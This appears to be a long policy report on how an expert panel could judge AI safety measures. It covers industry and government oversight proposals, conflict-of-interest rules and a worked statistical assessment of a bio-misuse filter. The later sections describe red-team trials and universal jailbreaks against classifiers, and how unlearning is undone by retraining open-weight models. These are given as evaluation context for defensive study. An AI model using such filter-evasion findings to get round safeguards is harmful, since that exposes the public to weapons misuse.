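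Hassabis argues for industry funding because the body would have to compete for "world-class technical talent" and buy computing power for large-scale tests, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). To offset the companies' influence, he suggested that its board include independent technical experts and people from the open-source AI community, Fortune (2026) reports. The body would develop its own tests and decide which models count as "frontier". If it found a major risk, it could coordinate a slowdown in development, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026).

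Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the biggest American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. His objection has some merit even if everyone involved means well. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that large developers already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complicated certification, while start-ups do not. A panel that reported on availability would at least expose the problem, because it would have to say whether a small company could use the measure that the standard required.

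The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had decided to go ahead without the government, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, under the provisional name Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says it is expected to set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, but that nobody has set out its enforcement powers.

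The Authority would also turn the companies' past safety promises into testable standards. The founders had not decided whether it would run tests itself or only write the standards, according to *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ* in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo. OpenAI has confirmed that the three companies are working on a standards body, but most of these details come from unnamed sources.

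Without government backing, the Authority could set standards as FINRA does but would lack FINRA's power to enforce them. FINRA can discipline brokers because American law requires most of them to belong to it and because the SEC backs its rules. Fortune notes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to such organisations and oversee them. A company that disliked the Authority's standards could presumably leave, or never join. The Authority would therefore be a good source of test methods for a panel, but it would be poorly suited to act as the panel's commissioning body.

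### Amodei's agency

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants a federal agency that could block a model's release from the day it opened. His comparison is with the Federal Aviation Administration, which decides whether a new type of aircraft may fly. (OpenAI's Sam Altman prefers a third model, the International Atomic Energy Agency, and proposes an American-led forum that would certify countries and companies and use access to advanced models as leverage.)

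The case for an agency is that no developer could withdraw from it. It would not have to wait for competitors to agree on a standard and, unlike the companies' Authority, it would answer to elected politicians. The objection is that those politicians might run it badly. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues that companies already have internal safety systems and need independent standard-setting and auditing, not a regulator under White House control.

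One episode in June 2026 supports both sides. After reports that someone had bypassed a safeguard, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. The order showed that a government can act quickly, but it also left people asking what evidence it was based on and how anyone could review it.

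A standing panel exists to answer questions such as how often the bypass worked and on what kinds of request, whether there was a less disruptive remedy than cutting off foreign users, and whether the measure was available, meaning that the company could carry out the order at all. An engineer could have answered the last question in an afternoon. A panel could have been useful without the power to block anything, provided the government consulted it before issuing the order.

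By December the agency still seemed to be only a proposal. Grande (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* that the leaders of both companies again called for tighter rules on 30 November.

### The White House accord and California's bills

In the meantime the American government had settled for a milder measure, a voluntary accord that President Trump and representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. Each company undertakes to set up internal controls, assign a team to check them, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee read the auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch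 over it. The accord has no legal force or penalties and names no agency to supervise it, as Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains.

The companies have since accepted some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that, at a meeting with the administration on 3 December, they agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year. The board committees aim to meet by 31 January 2027. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by the same date, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors.

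The accord lets companies choose their own auditors. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* counts this as an advantage because it avoids the usual problems of government licensing. The paper adds that the Federal Trade Commission might punish a company that broke a public promise. The obvious worry about letting a company choose its auditor is that it will choose a lenient one.

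Two 2025 California bills try to address this worry in different ways. As introduced, SB 813 would have the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. To be designated, an organisation would have to show how it would keep the risks from certified models acceptable. Developers of certified models would get some protection in lawsuits over injury or damage. AB 1405 is more modest and would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also take complaints about the auditors.

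SB 813 is attractive because private certifiers can hire specialists and update their methods faster than a legislature can amend a law, and because the legal protection that comes with a certificate gives developers a reason to take part voluntarily. But if several certifiers compete for the same customers, a developer can seek that protection from the most lenient one. The attorney general would have to notice the leniency and withdraw that certifier's designation. An attorney general's office is unlikely to have its own jailbreak experts, so a standing panel could help by testing the same filter that two certifiers had passed and publishing the result.

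### Breadth of membership against speed

People proposed an international panel on AI well before either of the present ones existed. In October 2023, a group including DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and former Google head Eric Schmidt called for an International Panel on AI Safety. Modeled on the IPCC, it would have told governments what AI systems could do and what might be coming. The Commission on Frontier AI, described in the previous section, dates from the same year. Both bodies were meant to improve understanding of AI, and would have assessed safety measures at most as a by-product.

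*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, a 2024 paper by researchers from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and elsewhere, argued that no single institution could lead the world to scientific agreement. The UN can involve every country, which makes the result hard to dismiss as one bloc's opinion, but involving governments slows the work and makes it more political. Independent scientists can write a narrower report on advanced AI more quickly, but they have a weaker claim to speak for the world. The paper recommended having both, and this is roughly what has happened. The Oxford group later supported a broad mandate for the UN panel, which fits this division of labour.

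The UN panel's history suggests that a broad body is slow to set up but can work fairly quickly once it exists. UN member states agreed on the idea in September 2024, adopted the resolution in August 2025 and appointed the panel in February 2026, about 17 months after they began. The panel published its brief on the July 2026 Hugging Face break-in that September, while the EU's panel, which has a more technical mandate, held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October. The evidence is thin, because a brief about a well-known incident is much easier to write than a finding on a new measure, and the EU's experts may have been giving private advice all along. Still, 40 people from every region of the world worked fast enough to be useful. It probably helped that no government had to approve the text.

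The UN panel's breadth did not win it universal support, however. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members, although the resolution creating the panel had passed by consensus six months before. The vote was 117 to 2, and Paraguay was the only other country opposed. The American delegate called the panel a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence, and said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, had already told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI.

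The panel cannot dictate anything, so the objection is wrong as a description of it. The objection makes more sense as a worry about what may follow the panel. More than 20 countries and the EU signed a declaration in September 2026 calling for binding international oversight of frontier AI, and governments that want such rules will quote the panel's reports. American officials also object to the pace of international bodies. Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, said in October that cybersecurity could not be handed over to "slow-moving" international institutions, though he was not talking about the panel.

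Whatever its merits, the opposition matters in practice because most frontier developers are American. A UN panel on safety measures would need evidence from those companies, and the US government would have little interest in helping the panel get it. An American panel would have easy access to the evidence, but other governments might read its findings as advertising for American products.

TEAP avoided part of this difficulty by having governments set the questions and small committees answer them. An AI panel could do the same, with a broad group of governments agreeing on a list of questions once a year. The governments would have to give up the right to edit the answers, as governments have already agreed to do for the UN's own panel.

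### Published science against private evidence

The UN panel and the *International AI Safety Report* draw mostly on published research, so anyone can check their reasoning. But the only published research on a new filter might be one paper by the people who built it. Developers know far more about their measures than they publish, and a panel that ignores this knowledge will often have to report that it cannot tell whether a measure works.

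A panel that accepts private evidence has to keep it private, so outsiders must trust its conclusions without seeing that evidence. Some of this secrecy is justified, because if the panel published the 20 requests that got past the filter, attackers could use them. Other details, such as how much the filter costs to run, are only embarrassing or commercially useful. The mandate should separate the two kinds, or sponsors will claim that publishing any of the evidence would help attackers.

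Developers have recently become more willing to give outsiders access. Anthropic and OpenAI have both said that they will embed external evaluators with "employee-like access", according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*. Hassabis's plan would give a standards body the model itself before release. But a month of access may not be enough. Suppose that testers send the chatbot 1,000 dangerous requests, once with the filter and once without it, and that two biologists can each grade 50 answers a day. Grading all 2,000 answers takes 20 working days, nearly all of a 30-day window. If the sponsor then repairs a fault, there is no time to test the repair. Software could grade the easy answers, but somebody would have to check the software. The claim about the invented training method concerns a model that does not exist yet, so 30 days of testing the current model would do little to settle it.

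A panel can make private evidence more credible by settling what it may publish before it sees any. In return for an assessment, the sponsor could agree that the panel will publish the version tested, the number and type of attacks, the share of attacks that got through and the share of ordinary requests refused. Details of the attacks would go into a confidential annex, which a second institute could use to repeat the trial. The sponsor should also agree that the panel may announce that an assessment took place, even if the sponsor withdraws halfway. Otherwise sponsors could withdraw when a measure was doing badly, and the public record would contain only the measures that did well.

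Competitors that share evidence face a legal problem, because American antitrust law restricts agreements between rival companies. Amodei has said that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver" before developers could coordinate on the pace of their work. A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to make their products worse and improve them more slowly. The Center for AI Safety suggests that the accord, under which the companies will meet regularly to set standards, may serve as the waiver, but it is unclear whether a court would agree. A panel set up by a government that collects evidence from each company separately should have fewer antitrust problems than a body the companies own.

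### Advice against authority

Members of an advisory panel can be frank about a measure that works poorly because their findings don't immediately shut down anyone's business. If the panel could block products, its findings would have legal consequences. Companies would send lawyers instead of engineers, and the panel would be tempted to adjust its technical judgment to support the decision it thought wise. It would also have to decide how much risk is tolerable, which should be the risk owner's job.

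A purely advisory panel on AI might publish excellent findings for years to no effect if it lacks the threat of regulation that backed TEAP.

The solution is to give the authority to a separate body alongside the panel, as the EU has done. The Australian government seems to be taking a similar approach. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), it announced on 10 November 2026 that it would legislate for mandatory protections on frontier AI, which a new regulator would enforce with technical expertise from the government's AI Safety Institute. Companies would have to allow independent evaluation and report incidents rapidly. There is no draft law yet, and the government has not said which companies the rules would cover or when they would start.

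A founder still has to decide how firmly the panel's findings should bind the regulator. The weakest option lets the regulator ignore them. A stronger rule would require it to reply in public within, say, 60 days and explain any disagreement. Stronger still, a law could give a finding automatic effect, as the ozone treaty's parties once did for countries that had no substitute for methyl bromide. If the law required every large chatbot service to install a filter six months after the panel found one to be effective, affordable and available, the panel would in practice be making the regulatory decision, whatever its mandate said. The duty to reply looks like the best starting point for AI because it makes a finding awkward to ignore without locking anyone into a measure that may stop working the following month.

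The United States currently has no regulator for a panel to work alongside. The closest equivalent is the auditors that the accord's signatories have promised to hire. The accord does not set technical standards for what they must test, so a panel could offer them its findings and methods as a common standard. An auditor could then check whether a company's filter matches the version the panel assessed and whether it performs as well in use. This would be useful, but a company that did badly could hire an auditor that uses a different standard.

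## Choosing members and handling conflicts of interest

The people who know most about safety filters are usually those who build them, and most of these people work for the few companies that would have to install a filter or hope to sell one. A panel may miss faults that any of them would have spotted if it leaves them out, but if it includes them, it has to convince readers that its findings don't serve their employers.

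Companies are also reluctant to send these people. Parson, in Issues in Science and Technology, counts the time of first-rate experts among a company's most valuable assets, and no company wants to use it to help a regulator restrict its business. When firms take part, it is usually because a subject has become too prominent to ignore, and their advice tends to be too vague to use or to defend current practice.

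### Parson's three conditions

Parson put TEAP's success down to three conditions:

1. The problems were hard enough and narrow enough that experts from several organisations could solve them together when one firm could not.
2. Members' knowledge overlapped, so they could check each other's claims, and their interests diverged, so they had a reason to.
3. Members had private reasons to take part, which were strong enough to make them come but not so competitive that they spent their time outmanoeuvring each other.

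In the ozone committees, companies that made substitutes for CFCs wanted a quick transition, and companies that used CFCs would bear the cost if it was too quick. Advocates of one substitute questioned the claims made for another. The treaty's negotiators distrusted the CFC producers because of their long history of obstruction, so the first assessment went ahead without the producers' experts, who could join from 1990.

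The hypothetical filter meets the first condition fairly well. Judging it requires experts who know pathogens, can bypass filters, and have run a filter for millions of users, and these are likely to be different people. A large developer may employ all of them, but it presumably sees mostly the attacks on its own products. The hypothetical training method meets the condition less well, because nobody yet knows what expertise is needed to determine whether it works.

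The second condition is harder to meet. According to Parson, where members' interests differ from the public's, they must also differ from each other. The ozone committees could draw on separate firms with separate interests, whereas a frontier developer may train the model, build the filter and run the chatbot. A panel of engineers from five such companies would argue hard about whose filter was best, but all five employers would gain from a finding that a strict standard was too expensive. An AI panel would have to find members with different interests outside the frontier developers, among firms that sell filters, small companies that build on other people's models, and researchers whose harmless questions the filters block.

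Whether the panel meets the third condition depends partly on the question. Parson found that participants stopped sharing information when they expected a judgment to bring large gains or losses to particular firms. He therefore left gas turbines, where a more efficient design can win the market, off his list of promising subjects for a climate panel. There are so few frontier AI developers that almost any finding on a named product brings such gains or losses. If a panel asks how good one company's filter is, rivals have a reason to attack the filter and the sponsor has a reason to hide its faults. The panel should first ask which attacks get past filters of this kind and what stops them, because every company can use the answer. It should do so even if the commissioning body mainly wants to know how good the one filter is.

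### The rules of the UN and EU panels

The UN panel's rules come from the resolution that created it, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Candidates must provide "full disclosure of all conflicts of interest", whether financial, professional or personal, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. The panel may include "no more than two selected candidates of the same nationality or affiliation" and cannot include anyone who works for the UN. Up to two employees of the same company may serve, and the United Nations' *FAQ* confirms that some members come from the private sector. The resolution has no rule on publishing the disclosures or on when a member must step aside.

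Over 2,600 people from more than 140 countries applied for the 40 seats on the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel. The American delegate complained about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen among them, according to the Inquirer, while the Secretary-General said that three UN bodies had reviewed the candidates independently. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine saw a potential conflict of interest in an expert whom Russia had nominated. Requiring candidates to disclose shares and consulting fees would not have resolved either objection.

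The EU panel's rules are much stricter about companies. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members, during their two-year term, from being employed by or having a contract with any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models if this could affect their independence. The ban covers far more companies than the frontier developers. Members must declare "any interest which may compromise or may reasonably be perceived to compromise" their independence, including relevant circumstances of close relatives, and the panel's secretariat publishes the declarations. The Commission also considers conflicts when it assigns members to a task. The ban does not cover past employers, and the article does not mention shares, though members would presumably have to declare any they hold.

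These rules have produced a panel whose members mostly work in universities. At least four-fifths of the members must also be nationals of EU countries or the three other countries of the European Economic Area, which leaves at most 12 of the 60 seats for everyone else. The European Commission's published list includes 11 members from other countries, only two of them American.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, had objected to the draft rules partly because it thought they did too little to secure technical expertise. Its *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) asked the Commission to name the fields it needed, such as training methods, model evaluation, safety engineering and cybersecurity, and to ensure that enough members could evaluate the most advanced models. The institute also opposed replacing departing members from a reserve list of earlier applicants,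 whose knowledge might be out of date, and wanted the experts on each task to have complementary skills.

The European Commission kept its broad wording and the reserve list, although it can issue a new call for candidates where necessary. However, its advertisement for the seats asked for a PhD or equivalent experience and listed model evaluation, risk mitigation and cybersecurity among the fields it wanted. The institute therefore got much of what it had asked for, but only in the advertisement, which the Commission can rewrite for the next term. The final regulation also relaxes the national quotas if they would leave an important field uncovered.

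Neither set of rules seems right for judging safety measures. The UN rules would let a sponsor's employee help write a finding on the sponsor's filter, as long as the employee disclosed the job. The EU rules would exclude that employee, but also the engineer from a rival company who is most likely to catch the sponsor exaggerating.

### Do financial interests change votes?

The best evidence comes from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts whether it should approve particular drugs. Members declare their financial interests and vote, so researchers can compare members' interests with their votes.

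Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, examined how financial ties related to 15,739 votes that 1,379 members cast at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Members whose only financial ties were to the sponsor (the company whose drug was under review) had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour, compared with members who had no ties. For members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors, the ratio was 1.16, which could easily be due to chance. For those who served on advisory boards for the sponsor alone, it was 4.97.

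If a member without ties has an even chance of supporting a drug, an odds ratio of 1.49 raises the chance to 60 per cent, and a ratio of 4.97 raises it to 83 per cent. The same researcher gave similar figures at a later conference, according to AJMC, a managed care journal. The chance of support rose by about 10 percentage points for ties to the sponsor in general, and from 50 to 85 per cent for an advisory role or ownership stake. The Milbank Quarterly's summary of the study, *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014), adds that members who had received honoraria from both sides were less likely to support the sponsor than members with no ties.

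The study does not prove that money changed anyone's mind, since a company may invite experts onto its advisory board because they already like its drug. Either way, a member whose vote the sponsor can predict is a poor judge of the sponsor's product.

Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, dispute the general view. Using the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, they found only a weak link between conflicts and votes for approval. Under a broader definition, members with conflicts were less likely to vote for approval. Members' expertise explained their votes better than conflicts did. They also found that after Congress effectively excluded members with conflicts, the average expertise on the committees fell sharply and votes for approval increased.

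Both men had worked on an earlier report, the Searle Civil Justice Institute's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2013), in which experts with conflicts voted for approval 64.2 per cent of the time and those without 62.6 per cent. The institute's board of overseers included senior lawyers from Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline. The studies may disagree partly because they counted different things. In the institute's data, 89 per cent of conflicts from 2002 to 2012 involved a competitor and only about a quarter involved the sponsor, so an average over all conflicts could hide the effect of exclusive ties to the sponsor. That cannot be the whole explanation, because in the same report members with sponsor ties and members with competitor ties voted for approval at the same rate.

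Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, reviewed 18 studies and found mixed evidence on whether conflicts affect how members vote. Conflicts also rarely seem to change a committee's decision. Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, examined votes from 76 meetings and found none in which excluding members with conflicts would have reversed the outcome. They describe one exception from outside their sample, a 2005 meeting on three painkillers. Members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93 per cent of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56 per cent for members without conflicts. Without the members who had taken fees, the committee would have recommended taking two of the drugs off the market.

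Gaffney (2015) points out in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* that committees influence the FDA through discussion, safety warnings and requests for further study, as well as through votes. This matters for a panel that works by consensus, because a member could soften a sentence in a finding without any vote recording the change.

On this evidence, a panel should not let people with an exclusive tie to the sponsor take part in the judgment. It has much less reason to exclude everyone the industry has ever paid.

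### The tools and what they cost

Of the ways to handle conflicts of interest, disclosure loses a panel the least expertise, although some good candidates will refuse to publish their family's finances. Disclosure does little unless people know what the panel will do with the information. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found this problem at the FDA. The FDA once published a ten-step method for judging members' financial conflicts, but it withdrew the method in 2019 and had not replaced it by March 2026 (GAO, *FDA Advisory Committees*, 2026).

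The disclosure form should cover more than pay. The National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity* treats "intellectual bias", meaning a member's overly firm convictions, as a separate problem from financial conflict. Such convictions will be common among people qualified to judge a training method, since many will have argued in print about whether such a method could ever work. Members who speak for the public need checking too. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, note that the FDA has paid less attention to such representatives, some of whom have ties to groups partly funded by drug companies.

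Recusal, where a member sits out a particular judgment, deprives a panel of that member's expertise. Lurie and colleagues mention a meeting on whether a diabetes drug harmed the heart that no cardiologist attended, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict. To avoid this, the FDA can grant a waiver when its need for a member's expertise outweighs its concern about the conflict, and it must publish its reasons at least 15 days before the meeting. GAO looked at 17 meetings on opioids and related drugs, for which the FDA had issued 496 invitations to members, and found 15 recusals and one waiver. The waiver went to a member with shares worth $25,000 to $50,000 in two competing firms. If these figures are typical, recusal need not leave a committee short of members, but a small AI panel could lose its only specialist in a field through a single recusal.

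Balancing members' interests keeps experts on the panel but makes the panel look less independent, since a newspaper could truthfully report that half its members worked for the industry. Pham-Kanter's results suggest that a consultant to four developers may be a safer choice than a consultant to one, though most people would rank them the other way.

Rivals who meet to discuss their products also need antitrust protection. TEAP's working groups had it, and Parson thought a similar climate panel would probably need government sponsorship to get it. An AI panel could have an official attend its meetings, ban talk of prices and release dates, and have companies send their costs to the secretariat, which would show members only the totals. But totals conceal little in such a small industry. If only two companies report, each can subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's. The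 secretariat might have to give members a wide range instead, which would make the cost estimate less useful.

Confidentiality can keep evidence from most of a panel's own members, as well as from outsiders. On the EU panel, a request for a company's private information needs the support of a third of the members, or 20 if all 60 seats are full. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary. If the Commission obtains the information, only the member leading the task and the contributors, normally two, may see it, for a limited time. On a full panel, the other 57 members have to trust them. If the three are a biologist, a jailbreak specialist and an engineer, nobody else with access can check the biologist's work, and the group lacks the overlap in knowledge that Parson considered essential.

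Closed meetings do have one clear benefit, which is candour. Sean Tunis, a former US health official, spoke at the conference that AJMC covered about an advisory committee for Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. He said experts would admit their doubts about the evidence in private, but almost none would do so at a microphone.

Security clearance requires a government to check each person before showing them secret material. An AI panel might need cleared members to see intelligence about would-be attackers or a list of the most dangerous questions. The EU's rules require members to follow its procedures for classified information and allow the Commission to weigh security concerns when it assigns tasks. Clearance takes time and is usually difficult for foreigners to get, so it would suit a national panel better than one with members from every region. It is best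 to require clearance only of the few members who need the material, and to have them write a summary the others can read.

### Nine members for the filter

Suppose the company that runs the chatbot also built the filter, which makes it the sponsor. So that members can check each other, the panel wants at least two people with each of three skills: recognising dangerous answers, breaking filters and building them. These nine members, like the filter, are invented.

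| Member | Reason for the seat | Declared interest |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Virologist at a government laboratory | Judges whether an answer would help make a weapon | None |
| 2. University biosecurity researcher | Shares the grading and goes over doubtful answers with the virologist | Wrote test questions for the sponsor last year, for pay; no other AI clients |
| 3. Freelance jailbreak specialist | Attacks the filter | Works for the sponsor and two rivals |
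| 4. Academic who studies attacks on filters | Attacks it by other methods | No payments; has long argued that any filter can be broken |
| 5. Engineer at a rival frontier developer | Has built a similar filter and knows the usual faults | Employer gains if this filter does badly |
| 6. Engineer at a firm that sells filters | Has fitted filters to other companies' chatbots | Employer gains if governments require filters |
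| 7. Manager at a small chatbot company | Knows what a small service could afford and install | Employer would have to buy a filter |
| 8. Economist, as chair | Checks the sampling and the cost estimates | None |
| 9. Vaccine researcher | Knows which ordinary questions should get through | Filters often refuse her questions |

Under the EU panel's rules, members 3, 5, 6 and 7 would probably have to leave. None of the remaining five has built a filter, and the only one skilled at breaking filters is convinced that all filters fail. Member 2 could stay because her contract has ended, even though she is the only member with an exclusive tie to the sponsor. The Commission could still keep her off this task.

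A better rule would recuse member 2 and keep the other eight. She could explain her test questions as a witness and then leave before the discussion. The sponsor's engineers could also appear as witnesses. The panel should listen to such witnesses with some caution. Gentilini and colleagues found that public speakers with financial conflicts at FDA meetings had three to six times the odds of giving favourable testimony.

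Even this one recusal leaves the virologist to grade all 2,000 answers alone. In the earlier example, two biologists split them and took 20 working days. He would need 40, which is longer than a 30-day testing window, and nobody would catch his mistakes. The panel should therefore have a reserve biologist ready, with any clearance already in place, before it asks the sponsor for evidence.

Some further recusals would leave too little expertise to go on:

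- Without members 3 and 4, the panel would have to rely on the sponsor's own attacks or pay an outside institute to design new ones.
- Without members 5 and 6, it could measure how often the filter fails but would struggle to judge whether the sponsor can repair it.
- Without member 7, it would be guessing about availability to small companies.

The panel could lose member 9 more easily, because other researchers could send in examples of questions that the filter had wrongly refused.

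Members 5 and 6 are the best qualified to read the filter's design documents, but both work for competitors, so the sponsor has good reason to withhold the documents from them. They could submit written questions and see only the answers. Or the panel could find an engineer who has recently left the industry and sold any shares, and have that person read the documents in their place. Such engineers exist, but their knowledge of filters goes out of date quickly, so the panel would have to keep finding new ones.

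## Judging effectiveness when a measure can be tested

The sponsor of the hypothetical filter claims that it stops 95 per cent of the usable answers the chatbot would otherwise give to dangerous biology questions. The panel can attack the filter directly, so it has a good chance of finding out whether this is true. It will mostly struggle to decide what the 95 per cent refers to, and whether it would hold against people trying hard to beat the filter.

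### The threat, the claim and the baseline

A filter that stops a curious student may not stop a trained virologist who has a month to work on it. The panel should therefore write down who the attacker is, what they already know, what access they have and how many attempts they can make. For the hypothetical filter, the attacker might be someone without laboratory training who has an ordinary paid account and a few weeks to try.

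*Constitutional Classifiers*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), describes its threat unusually clearly. The measure it tests is real but similar to the invented filter. One program checks requests, and another can cut an answer off while the model is still writing it. The threat is a non-expert who wants help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. This person cannot spot a wrong answer, so the answers have to be reliable, and the work takes many steps, so the person needs detailed answers to most of a long list of questions. The researchers therefore tested a claim about "universal" jailbreaks, meaning single methods that each get detailed answers to the great majority of questions in a field.

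The test counted only jailbreaks that worked on every question, so its result doesn't show that the filters block all dangerous answers. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed by this rule because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps. Whether those gaps matter depends on the attacker. A novice who gets four answers out of ten is probably stuck, but an expert may have needed only one. The panel should specify which kind of attacker it is considering before it sees any results. Otherwise the sponsor can pick whichever kind the filters happened to stop.

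The attacker's access can matter more than skill. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights) can switch off its filters. In their November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues cite research on "unlearning", which trains a model to suppress dangerous knowledge. Retraining on fewer than 100 examples reversed it. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data seems to last better. According to the 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues, this can resist harmful retraining ten times as well as defences that developers add afterwards. The panel should limit its finding on the filter to chatbots that the company runs on its own computers.

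The baseline for the filter is the same chatbot with its safety training and no filter. Sharma and colleagues showed how much the choice of baseline matters by sending a random tenth of the requests from their trial to four versions of a model. About 16 per cent succeeded against a version without safety training, and 14 per cent against one with safety training alone. Adding a filter on requests reduced this to 2 per cent, and then adding a filter on answers reduced it to 0.5 per cent. The two filters together are 96 per cent effective compared with safety training alone. The second filter is 75 per cent effective compared with a model that already has the first, and a firm that sold only the second filter should quote that figure.

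### Choosing the metric

The filter cuts the share of dangerous requests that get a usable answer from 40 per cent to 2 per cent. This is a relative reduction of 95 per cent and an absolute reduction of 38 percentage points, and the panel should report both. If the chatbot's own training had already cut the share to 4 per cent, a filter that lowered it to 0.2 per cent would also be 95 per cent effective, but it would prevent 38 usable answers per 1,000 dangerous requests instead of 380.

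The 2 per cent comes from only 20 successes in 1,000 requests, so it may differ from the true rate by chance. The true rate could plausibly be between about 1.2 and 3.1 per cent, which puts the filter's effectiveness between 92 and 97 per cent.

All these figures describe a single attempt. If an attacker can keep trying, and each try is independent of the last, effectiveness falls quickly:

| Attempts | Chance of success without the filter | Chance of success with it | Effectiveness |
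|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 2% | 95% |
| 10 | 99% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 87% | 13% |

Real attempts are not independent. If the same 20 questions get through every time and the others never do, repeating a blocked question achieves nothing. The company may also close an account after a few blocked requests. The panel can check whether repetition helps by having testers repeat a sample of the requests, which takes little work.

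A success rate also depends on which attacks the testers send. Sharma and colleagues found that 14 per cent of the requests from their trial succeeded against a model protected only by safety training. In a second experiment, on chemical weapons, 86 per cent did. For that experiment they had removed every attack that failed even on an unprotected model, whereas testers in the trial had probably altered many questions so much to get them past the filters that the answers were no longer dangerous. Improved filters reduced the 86 per cent to less than 5 per cent. This figure is not comparable with the earlier 0.5 per cent, because the attacks were different. On the original attacks, the improved filters did better than the old ones.

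Another option is to measure the attacker's effort. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of government testing, compares two leading systems released six months apart. Experts found a universal jailbreak for questions about biological misuse in both. This took 10 minutes on the first system, using a weakness that was already public, and more than seven hours on the second, about 40 times as long, using a new method. Hours of expert work are easy to understand and bear some relation to what an attack would cost. However, they measure only the first discovery, and later attackers may need only ten minutes once someone publishes the seven-hour jailbreak.

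The panel has to report wrongly blocked requests alongside any measure of effectiveness, because a filter that blocked everything would be 100 per cent effective. It should measure how often this happens to the people most likely to be affected. Sharma and colleagues found that their improved filters raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points across ordinary traffic, but the increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

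### When nothing gets through

Suppose the sponsor improves the filter and the next trial produces no usable answers at all. The panel still cannot report a success rate of zero. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If n independent attempts all fail, the 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. After 3,000 failed attempts, the upper bound is about 0.1 per cent, which still allows 1,000 successes in a million attempts. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million attempts without a success.

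The attempts must also be independent, and in test sets they often are not. Testers can produce 3,000 requests by rewording 30 questions a hundred times each. A filter that recognises a question in one wording will probably recognise it in most others, so this trial may provide little more evidence than 30 independent attempts. The upper bound would then be about 10 per cent.

The rule can be applied to people as well as requests. For their main trial, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 of 800 applicants and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that would answer ten forbidden questions. They estimate that 183 people took an active part and that participants put in more than 3,000 hours. Participants submitted 113 reports, none of which answered all ten questions in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. If each active participant counts as one trial, the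 upper bound is 3/183, or 1.6 per cent, so the result is compatible with about one in 60 such people being able to find a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic then ran a week-long public challenge in February 2025, with eight questions instead of ten. It drew 339 people, and at least one got through all eight levels. The set-up was different, so this result does not contradict the first trial, but the upper bound allows for results like it.

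### Testers who do not work for the sponsor

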